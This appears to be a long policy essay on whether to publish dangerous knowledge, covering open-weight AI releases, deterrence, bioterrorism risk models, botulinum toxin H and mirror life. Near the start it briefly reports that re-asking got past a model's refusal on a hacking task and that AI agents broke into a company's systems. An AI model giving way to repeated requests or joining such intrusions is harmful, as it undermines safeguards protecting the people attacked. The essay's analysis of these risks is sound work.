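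The comparison can also mislead when developers release many models in succession. Suppose each new open model raises a risk by 5 per cent over the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times as high. A similar problem arises when several papers each publish a small part of a dangerous method. Measuring every release against a fixed starting point, as well as against the previous model, would show the total increase.

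Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue for restriction and look for other ways to get the benefits of openness. One is structured access, which Pilz and colleagues say could let outside researchers examine a model without making its weights public. A developer that controls access can watch for misuse, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails, but it permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights. AISI adds that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, asking again was enough to get past the refusal.

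Restricting access to models can also hamper defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes a software executive who says Hugging Face used it because the company couldn't get access to closed models that were capable enough. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks that is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

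Both sides of the debate over open models have commercial interests. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them. In a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and Nvidia say that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, but concede that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards on everyone once the weights are public.

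Seger now works at the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation. *Media Monitor* cites her as saying that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. This is compatible with her earlier paper, because someone can want most models to be open and still object to releasing the most dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that restrictions are now the greater danger, because they would harm innovation and liberty. That may be true of current models, but it doesn't settle what a government should do about a future model that could help cause a pandemic.

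Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions would not control the supply. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they commit to releasing open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk tests. The tests would make these releases safer than ordinary ones only if companies were willing to miss the schedule when a model fails.

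China's position could change. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech but also said AI must remain secure and controllable. Governments can still try to control other things that attackers need. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

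### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share its patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published details of the model's design, data and training methods but withheld the larger versions. It released those in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019, and said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

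Two students replicated GPT-2 before its full release, and they needed only published knowledge and computing power they could get. Withholding the weights would have given much more protection four years later, with GPT-4. Even if OpenAI had published everything else about the model, training a copy could have cost up to $100 million, which two students could not have raised. Withholding weights therefore protects most when training is very expensive, and protects less as published methods make training cheaper.

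A staged release lets a developer stop if it sees people misusing an early version, but a few months without visible misuse of a weaker model may reveal little about a stronger one. GPT-2's staged release was also a fairly mild test, because OpenAI feared fake news and reviews. Waiting for evidence of misuse would be a poor safeguard for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

### What laboratories publish now

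Leading companies seem to publish less about their most valuable work than they used to. Pilz and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of the technical information the company had given about GPT-2. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI. Google researchers had published the Transformer in 2017, and the industry built on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ...".

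*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, also reports a recent decline in disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The index covers much more than research papers. Companies that put more effort into reporting also score considerably higher, so some of the fall may reflect less effort rather than a decision to withhold information.

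Academic AI research, by contrast, may be becoming more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examines papers from five leading conferences and argues that sharing code and data matters more now that 94 per cent of those papers report empirical work. But a study of published papers can't include the results that companies decided not to publish.

The companies' main motive appears to be competition. Fortune (2026) describes the DeepMind embargo as an attempt to stop rivals benefiting from strategically sensitive work. Pilz and colleagues mention possible misuse as a second reason the industry is reluctant to publish. A company guarding its profits won't necessarily withhold the results most useful to an attacker. It may also withhold information that outsiders need to judge how dangerous its models are.

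Leading companies also don't keep their methods secret from one another for long. Pilz and colleagues say that unpublished methods spread when other companies discover them independently or hire people who know them. Fortune reports that 60 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Like the nuclear scientists who trained abroad, they take unpublished knowledge with them. This knowledge goes mostly to companies that can already afford to train the largest models, and very little of it reaches small groups that cannot.

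## Small groups, deterrence and the number of possible attackers

Knowledge that stays with a few governments or rich companies can still do harm, but other people know who has it and can watch, bargain with or threaten them. Nobody can do that to thousands of strangers who have downloaded a file. A publication that would be tolerable if only states could use it may therefore be dangerous if small groups can use it too.

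The risk also depends on how many people can use the knowledge. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that if very few actors are willing to attack, this is not alarming when only a handful have the means. Suppose one in a million actors with a weapon of mass destruction would use it. If ten governments have one, the chance that any of them would use it is about one in 100,000. If ten million people have one, about ten of them will use it.

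### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment works on an attacker that can be identified and has something to lose. Roughly, the attacker holds back if the chance that the victim identifies it, multiplied by its loss from retaliation, is greater than its hoped-for gain. For example, if a government's hoped-for gain has an invented value of 10 and the loss of its cities and army a value of 1,000, it should hold back if it thinks the victim has more than a 1 in 100 chance of identifying it.

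Retaliation is less likely when an attacker can hide its role. A government can hardly deny firing missiles, but a deliberate outbreak of disease may look natural. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Leaders who believed they could disguise an attack that well might not fear retaliation.

An attacker who expects to die has little to fear from punishment, so even certain identification may not deter them. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He argues that while any such people exist, deterrence is not enough against a sufficiently destructive weapon, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

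Most governments are reluctant to use a contagious disease as a weapon, even without threats from others, because it could spread back to their own people. But this restraint depends on the attacker caring about those people and expecting the disease to reach them. Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The same article finds no evidence that any state programme has directly tried to make a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. However, it warns that deterrence could give a state a reason to try, because nobody could ignore the threat of a weapon that would ruin everyone.

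Deterrence by denial works even on people who are hidden or willing to die, because they usually still want the attack to succeed. But it requires something that can be guarded, and it has to work every time, which gets harder as the number of attackers grows. If each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. A defence also deters only people who know how good it is. Al-Qaeda began its biological programme because it believed the weapons were simple to make, so the actual difficulty frustrated its efforts but did not deter it from trying.

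### Whether more nuclear states make war less likely

If threats deter governments, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might even help keep the peace. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued this from 1981 onwards and debated it with fellow political scientist Scott Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

Waltz thought nuclear weapons made the consequences of a war so obvious that even a reckless leader could understand them. A small arsenal can deter an attack, because the enemy cannot be sure of destroying every warhead, and losing one or two cities would outweigh almost anything the enemy could win. He also expected few countries to acquire the weapons, and Montgomery quotes his description of their spread as "glacial".

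Sagan replied that governments act through large organisations, which do not always behave as a calculating leader would want. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it finishes building its own weapons. They may leave warheads where an enemy could destroy them in a first strike, or follow routines that lead to accidents. Sagan worried most about these failings in new nuclear states where civilians had weak control over the armed forces.

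The two men read the same history differently. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought each other at Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year. The war stayed small, as Waltz would expect, but the weapons had not prevented it and may have made Pakistan bolder. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, yet Bostrom notes that historians have since found many incidents that seem to have brought the world close to one. As with the disputed biology papers, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it for 81 years.

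If Waltz is right, publishing a design that helped one more government build a bomb would do little harm and might prevent a war. Sagan argues that every new arsenal adds some risk of accident or miscalculation. That would make Muth's proposed archive dangerous if it created new nuclear states, but it would also make the archive's safety advice more valuable to states that already have weapons. Sagan's case seems stronger, because Waltz's holds only if every nuclear government keeps its weapons secure and under control for as long as it has them.

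Even Waltz's argument assumes that a country can strike back after an attack. Bostrom imagines technology that takes this ability away, for instance by making it easy to track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The side that struck first might then survive almost unharmed, so each side would have reason to fear that the other was about to strike. Very few states and no terrorist groups could use a paper on tracking submarines, but publishing it might raise the risk of catastrophe more than publishing a bomb design would. Limiting knowledge to states is therefore reassuring only if that knowledge does not weaken deterrence between them.

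### Easy nukes

The scarcity of inputs has to prevent many of the attacks by small groups that deterrence would prevent if the attackers were states. In a thought experiment, Bostrom removes this scarcity to test how much depends on it.

In Bostrom's imaginary history, Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery, which is impossible in reality. He wants to keep this secret, but he can only persuade other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why, and that spreads the secret. With Einstein's help he convinces President Roosevelt, who bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the government is hiding, and some work it out. One of them talks or publishes, and scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own.

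The government could try to control the ingredients instead, as Muth would. But it can't remove metal from a modern economy, and people would hide batteries and pieces of glass. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what happens to destroy many cities. Survivors would abandon the remaining cities, and governments would raid homes and punish possession of the materials with death. He regards this as the optimistic version, since in the other one societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

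The experiment illustrates what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

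The more harm a single use of a weapon can do, the harder the weapon must be to make if that difficulty is to protect people. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the first produced one bulky nuclear bomb with a force of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the second produced a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

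Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He thinks halving their number would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future technology would need one attacker, ten or thousands. He treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. On a logarithmic scale, halving a number moves it about three-tenths of the way down one tenfold range, which is 10 per cent of the total if the uncertainty covers three ranges and 5 per cent if it covers six.

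The same reasoning applies in reverse to publication. A paper that doubled the number of people able to attack would add only about 5 or 10 percentage points to the risk, while one that multiplied it by 1,000 would cross at least three of the six ranges. So on Bostrom's assumptions, the main worry is the few papers that make an attack possible for a new class of people.

### Objections to the thought experiment

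The economist Robin Hanson has yet to see evidence that the real world is moving towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people say small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, but that nobody has shown him a data series with this trend. He also worries about basing policy on very unlikely extremes, as lawyers worry that "bad cases make bad law".

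Hanson is right to ask for data. The falling cost of AI-assisted hacking is perhaps the closest thing to it, but it measures how cheaply someone can attack, not how much damage the attack does. Still, a flat trend would not refute Bostrom, who is concerned with a discovery that nobody has made yet. He calls the hypothesis an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This claim is so modest that almost no evidence could count against it.

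A second objection concerns the remedy. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, which he calculates would cost about $140 per person each year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. A government with that power could do terrible things, perhaps for a very long time. Bostrom does not deny this, but he mostly leaves aside the arguments against such surveillance because, he says, they are already well known. His paper therefore cannot show that the remedy would do more good than harm.

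The thought experiment gives only limited support to secrecy, because secrecy fails first in the story and Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. He does oppose research into laser enrichment, which could weaken the barrier that has protected the world so far. He and Muth agree that this barrier matters more than hiding how a bomb works, but Muth assumes it will last, while Bostrom asks what happens if someone finds a way around it.

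### The risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a simple mathematical model to ask whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones are more likely to cause a biological disaster.

In the model, an actor has to pass *N* steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power and follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest. If the chance of passing one step is *p*, the chance of passing all of them is *pᴺ*. The number of actors at each level of power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

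The table applies this to two groups, using invented numbers and assuming that every actor tries once. It gives the expected number of successes.

| Steps to pass | 10 strong actors, 90% chance at each step | 10,000 weak actors, 10% chance at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10 |

If an attack takes six steps, strong actors would cause almost all disasters, even though weak actors are a thousand times more common. If it takes three, weak actors would cause more than half. Sandberg and Nelson also find that the culprit is probably powerful when there are many steps, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number falls. Removing a step raises strong actors' successes by about a tenth and multiplies weak actors' by ten. A publication that removes a whole step therefore mainly helps weak actors, whom nobody can identify or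 threaten.

The effect of a publication depends on which step it removes. Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step does most to limit what actors can achieve. Lewis and colleagues similarly think that the information that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that weak actors hardly matter because by far the hardest step is finding out whether a newly designed organism will spread in the real world, as it must to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can work this out from the organism's design, he says, so finding out would take a large and expensive programme. He concludes that intelligence agencies should look for such programmes and that governments should worry less about controlling what large numbers of biologists can obtain.

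If Montague is right, a paper that helped with any other step would add little to the danger from small groups. But he presents his argument as theory and has no data to support his estimate that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. His argument also covers only new organisms. He makes an exception for smallpox, but thinks an outbreak would probably be manageable because doctors would recognise the disease and already have vaccines. Montague also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors make up most of the danger. But they report in their abstract that the culprit is likely to be powerful unless there are few steps, so his view is closer to theirs than he suggests.

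### Comparing five states with 100,000 people

The risk chain starts with an actor who already intends harm, so comparing states with individuals also requires estimating how many of each would want to attack. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose each of five hostile states has a 0.5 chance of being able to make a certain weapon, and a state that can make it has a 0.001 chance of using it in a given year. The expected number of attacks by states is 5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0025 a year, or one every 400 years on average. Now suppose 100,000 individuals have some relevant training, one in 100,000 of them is willing to attack in a given year, and one in 1,000 of those willing succeeds. The expected number of attacks by individuals is 100,000 × 0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year, less than half the number expected from states.

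Then somebody publishes a paper that makes individuals four times as likely to succeed but contains nothing new to the states. The figure for individuals rises to 0.004, making them the greater danger, and the total risk nearly doubles, from 0.0035 to 0.0065. The paper would have added no risk if states were the only ones able to use it.

The conclusion is only as good as the guesses about willingness and success, and small changes to them reverse it.

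| Assumption about the 100,000 individuals | Before publication | After publication | Greater danger (states stay at 0.0025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per million willing, 1 in 1,000 succeed | 0.001 | 0.004 | States before, individuals after |
| 1 per million willing, 1 in 1,000 succeed | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | States throughout |
| 0.3 per million willing, 1 in 10 succeed | 0.003 | 0.012 | Individuals throughout |

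The willingness figure in the last row comes from GovAI's model of lone attackers. The assumed rates are about 0.3 attempts a year per million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could make a dangerous virus, and about 0.03 per million other science and engineering graduates who could. These rates are judgements, since nobody can count such people. Without any help from AI, the model's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a seventyfold difference. Six experts and five skilled forecasters gave similar central estimates, but they were reviewing the model at the time, which may have pulled their answers towards it.

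In its model, GovAI also assumes that twice as many of the capable graduates will try when AI makes the work easier, because people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do. The calculation above leaves out this effect. If the imaginary paper doubled willingness as well as quadrupling success, the figure for individuals would be 0.008 instead of 0.004.

Counting attacks also leaves out the harm each one does, which is at least as uncertain. A government might use a weapon on one army and then stop, or it might start a world war. An individual with a contagious virus might infect nobody or millions.

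### How many people have tried

After Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack in 1995, many experts thought the cult had broken a taboo and would soon inspire imitators, while others doubted it, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The doubters have been closer to the truth so far. A database of incidents involving unconventional weapons listed 107 cases of bioterrorism as of its 2017 update, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* calls the record relatively meagre. Very few groups, among them Aum and al-Qaeda, are known to have sought weapons that could kill on a large scale. Aum's leader hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan, according to Leitenberg (2018) in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*.

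It is harder to say why there have been so few attempts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to limited technology and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Some may have decided that success was too unlikely to try, and a record of attempts would miss them. But cars and guns already let almost anyone kill dozens of strangers, and hardly anyone uses them that way, which suggests that the wish itself is rare. Neither argument provides an estimate of how many people would be willing. For a weapon that needs only one successful user, the difference between one willing person in a million and one in a hundred million could decide whether publication is safe.

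The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known case of an attack that apparently came from inside a research laboratory. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. Scientists quoted in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an article on a Swiss project, described the attack as the only large-scale misuse of research in their field so far. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

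If the FBI was right, Ivins had decades of practice, a well-equipped laboratory and lawful access to the organism, all of which Aum and al-Qaeda lacked and none of which came from a journal article. The case fits the view that skill and access are the main barriers, but it weakens the assumption that those barriers keep weapons from people who would use them. The calculation above multiplies willingness by ability, which is valid only if the two are independent, and here the same person apparently had both. The threat of punishment was also a poor deterrent. Investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later cleared him and paid him a settlement.

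One insider is too few to show whether lone attackers are the main danger. Nelson, who built the risk chain with Sandberg, and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since argued that AI companies concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* as saying that this leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously neglected. The best protection also depends on the attacker. Restricting a paper might hinder a terrorist group that has a laboratory but not the knowledge, but it would not hinder an insider like the man the FBI accused. Bostrom suggests screening applicants to the relevant laboratories in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists can use it.

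## When publication helps defenders

The people who would have to stop an attack also read scientific papers. If a publication helps them more than it helps attackers, keeping it secret makes everyone less safe.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would each have had the knowledge anyway, and whether each can use it. They ask three more questions about defenders alone: how many more people will work on a solution once they read about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and what it would cost to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

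### Software, locks, centrifuges and viruses

Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders. A program usually has many hidden flaws, so its maker learns something useful from a report of one. Patches are quick to write and send out, and they remove the flaw completely. Attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, so secrecy would protect little. Researchers who find a flaw therefore normally tell the maker first and the public later. The delay is often about a month. One of the students who replicated GPT-2 pointed this out when he criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer to release the full model.

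This advantage is now less reliable. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and some users install it late. AI models can now exploit that delay cheaply, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Software makers can still fix their products, but they have less time to get the fix to all users.

A fix can also exist but be too expensive to deploy widely. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and office buildings use. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such weaknesses was routine in his field. Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute to warn against applying one field's publishing habits to another.

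Uranium enrichment is at the other extreme, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bomb shelter. Publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without helping either protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some basic facts, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, do help with protection, and that a country with its own bomb may deter an attack. Inspectors and intelligence agencies need to know what a centrifuge plant requires in order to spot one, but governments can give their own inspectors that information without publishing it.

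Publishing research on a pathogen helps defenders if scientists can make a countermeasure before an attacker can use the research. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine developers began working from it within days. But there is still no vaccine against HIV after more than 40 years. Suppose a paper lets scientists produce a vaccine in two years. If an attacker would need three years to use the same paper, publishing it makes people safer. If the attacker would need only one, people are exposed for a year, or longer if governments are slow to buy the vaccine.

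| What somebody publishes | Is there a good defence? | What does it cost to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, within weeks | Little, since updates are mostly automatic |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Yes, different locks | A great deal, since someone must change each lock by hand |
| A centrifuge design | Hardly any | Does not arise |
| A finding about a virus | For some viruses, after months or years | A lot, since people need doses and somebody to give them |
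| A way to imitate voices | Only partial ones | A lot, since people would have to change their habits |

### Why AI research may lack software's advantage

The last row of the table is Shevlane and Dafoe's main worry about AI. People who publish AI models often borrow two arguments from computer security, that attackers will build the model anyway and that defenders need to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse tends to exploit the way people deal with one another, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Warning the public about fake text has a similar drawback, because people may start to distrust true reports as well.

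Software that detects AI-generated content gives only limited protection. To catch a faked voice, somebody would have to monitor telephone calls, pay for the computation and put up with some real voices being flagged as fake. Defenders may also gain little from reading a paper, because a company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and could probably have made the discovery itself. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

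Their examples come from 2019 and mostly concern deception. Some of the misuses that have worried people more since then do not fit the argument. When an AI model finds software flaws, the remedy is still a patch, and defenders can run the same model on their own code. When a model helps someone make a virus, the remedy is a vaccine or a drug, which takes longer to develop and deliver. It makes more sense to ask what a particular model would let an attacker do, and whether anyone can remedy it, than to ask whether AI research as a whole favours defence.

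### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a technology's offence-defence balance can reverse as both sides put in more effort.

Their clearest model concerns software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them while the defender finds and patches *D*, both searching at random. The attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws left to exploit. The table applies this to a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

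| Flaws each side finds | Working flaws the attacker can expect to hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people searching at random seldom find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because it has few flaws left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where the invader can concentrate its forces on a gap in a long border until the defending army is large enough to leave no gaps.

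They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must win wherever it has full protection, and with enough investment it must be able to protect every point fully. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, an attack must fail overall if it fails at every point, and do real damage if it succeeds at any point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping one missile. On average, one missile gets through when ten interceptors meet ten missiles, and ten get through when 100 meet 100. The defender would need an almost solid wall of interceptors, and they would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

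The software model unrealistically assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe also point out that attackers and defenders may find the same flaws with automatic tools, which would help defenders sooner. They call the tools' short-term effect ambiguous.

Publishing a tool that finds flaws is like making both sides search harder, so whether it helps defenders depends on how thoroughly they already search. Publishing a single flaw reveals it to both sides, and the defender wins if it can patch it in time. Publishing a centrifuge design reveals to both sides something neither can defend against.

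The result probably does not apply to one rare attack by a small group. In the model, both sides' efforts increase together, but a small group cannot keep up with a government or a large company, so more defence against it helps from the start. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the group finds only one. That flaw has a 50 per cent chance of still working if the defenders have patched 50 flaws, and a 10 per cent chance if they have patched 90.

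But there may be many such groups. If 20 of them each find one flaw independently, and the defenders have patched 90, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one group has found an unpatched flaw. When a single success would be catastrophic, that chance matters more than the average number of gaps.

Contagious diseases may also not meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. Some viruses have no effective vaccine, so the defender does not win even where it concentrates all its effort. No one can stockpile a vaccine against every virus that somebody might release. Defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, come closer to leaving no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, and their result does not guarantee that biological defence will eventually win.

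### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

The United States stockpiles antitoxin in case terrorists use botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. In October 2013 scientists led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced the first new form of the toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby, named it type H, and reported that the available antitoxins did not work against it.

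At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* printed the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. The Scientist's *Secret Botulism Paper Published* called this the first time such a paper had left out a sequence. The editors planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

Other scientists wanted the bacterium that made the toxin so they could develop an antitoxin or find out whether a new one was needed. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Arnon for the bacterium in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked for at least part of the sequence, because without it laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by type H. He says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson,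 who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained that nobody outside California could check whether type H was new.

The journal had said that a government committee approved the papers. Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of the federal health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. The government had not seen the papers or recommended withholding the sequence.

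When the CDC tested type H botulinum toxin, the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against it. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) explains that type H was a natural hybrid of two known forms, and the antitoxin recognised part of it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California researchers had used an older, weaker antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*. Federal scientists knew the CDC's early results when they published the toxin's sequence in December 2014.

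The original alarm had some basis. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), including Arnon, concluded that existing antitoxin works against the new toxin, but less readily than against its closest relative. They thought this could matter for treatment.

Keeping the sequence from the public for 14 months probably did little harm in itself. The serious mistake was keeping the bacterium from the CDC, which could have tested the antitoxin before the papers came out. Instead, any potential attacker could read that the American stockpile could not stop the toxin, while the CDC had no way to check that claim and correct it. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure was the better choice in this case, partly because terrorists would have needed considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon.

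Arnon could also have waited. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but advised publishing everything in a year or two, after scientists had developed countermeasures. Ron Fouchier, whose own bird flu paper had caused a similar dispute, made much the same point to the journalist Helen Branswell, asking "Why rush now?" David Hooper, one of the editors, answered that the discovery was important enough for scientists to hear about promptly.

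Paul Keim, a former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the Californians for considering misuse without being told to. But he thought they could have shared the sequence confidentially, as hospitals and banks share sensitive records. They could have given it to a neutral third party, so that no scientist could use secrecy to hold back a competitor, or set an expiry date on the restriction. They did neither, so other scientists had to work out the sequence again.

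To share the sequence confidentially, the state health laboratory would have needed better protections than it had. Arnon worried that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law, and that hackers would try to steal it. His team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

### The warning about mirror life, 2024

Arnon's papers described something that already existed in nature. The warning about mirror life concerned something that nobody could yet make.

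Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to notice one. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, which called for a broad discussion of the danger (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024).

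The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that researchers published a 299-page technical report with an article on mirror life. Several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. The researchers thought the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates ten to 30 years.

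Publication can help here even if nobody finds a treatment, because scientists can prevent the threat by not building a mirror organism. The people most likely to build one were well-meaning researchers who did not know the risk, and only a public warning could reach them all. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the article, argues that people can avoid the threat only if it is widely known. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a RAND report, calls secrecy infeasible and destabilising because the materials and skills are spread around the world. It adds that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, which is a reason to warn researchers beforehand.

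The warning could also encourage misuse. According to the same RAND summary, somebody might pursue mirror life believing it could be a controllable weapon, and al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons shows that public alarm can attract people who would use them. But American officials had described those weapons as simple to make, whereas Adamala and colleagues described something that would take major advances and large investments. No small group could act on the warning soon, and this lead time makes it a good case for publishing. If a laboratory came close to succeeding, the same publicity would be more dangerous, and publishing details of its methods would be much more so.

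The lead time helps only if somebody uses it. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out how they would respond. The American funding ban issued that month doesn't bind foreign or privately funded laboratories.

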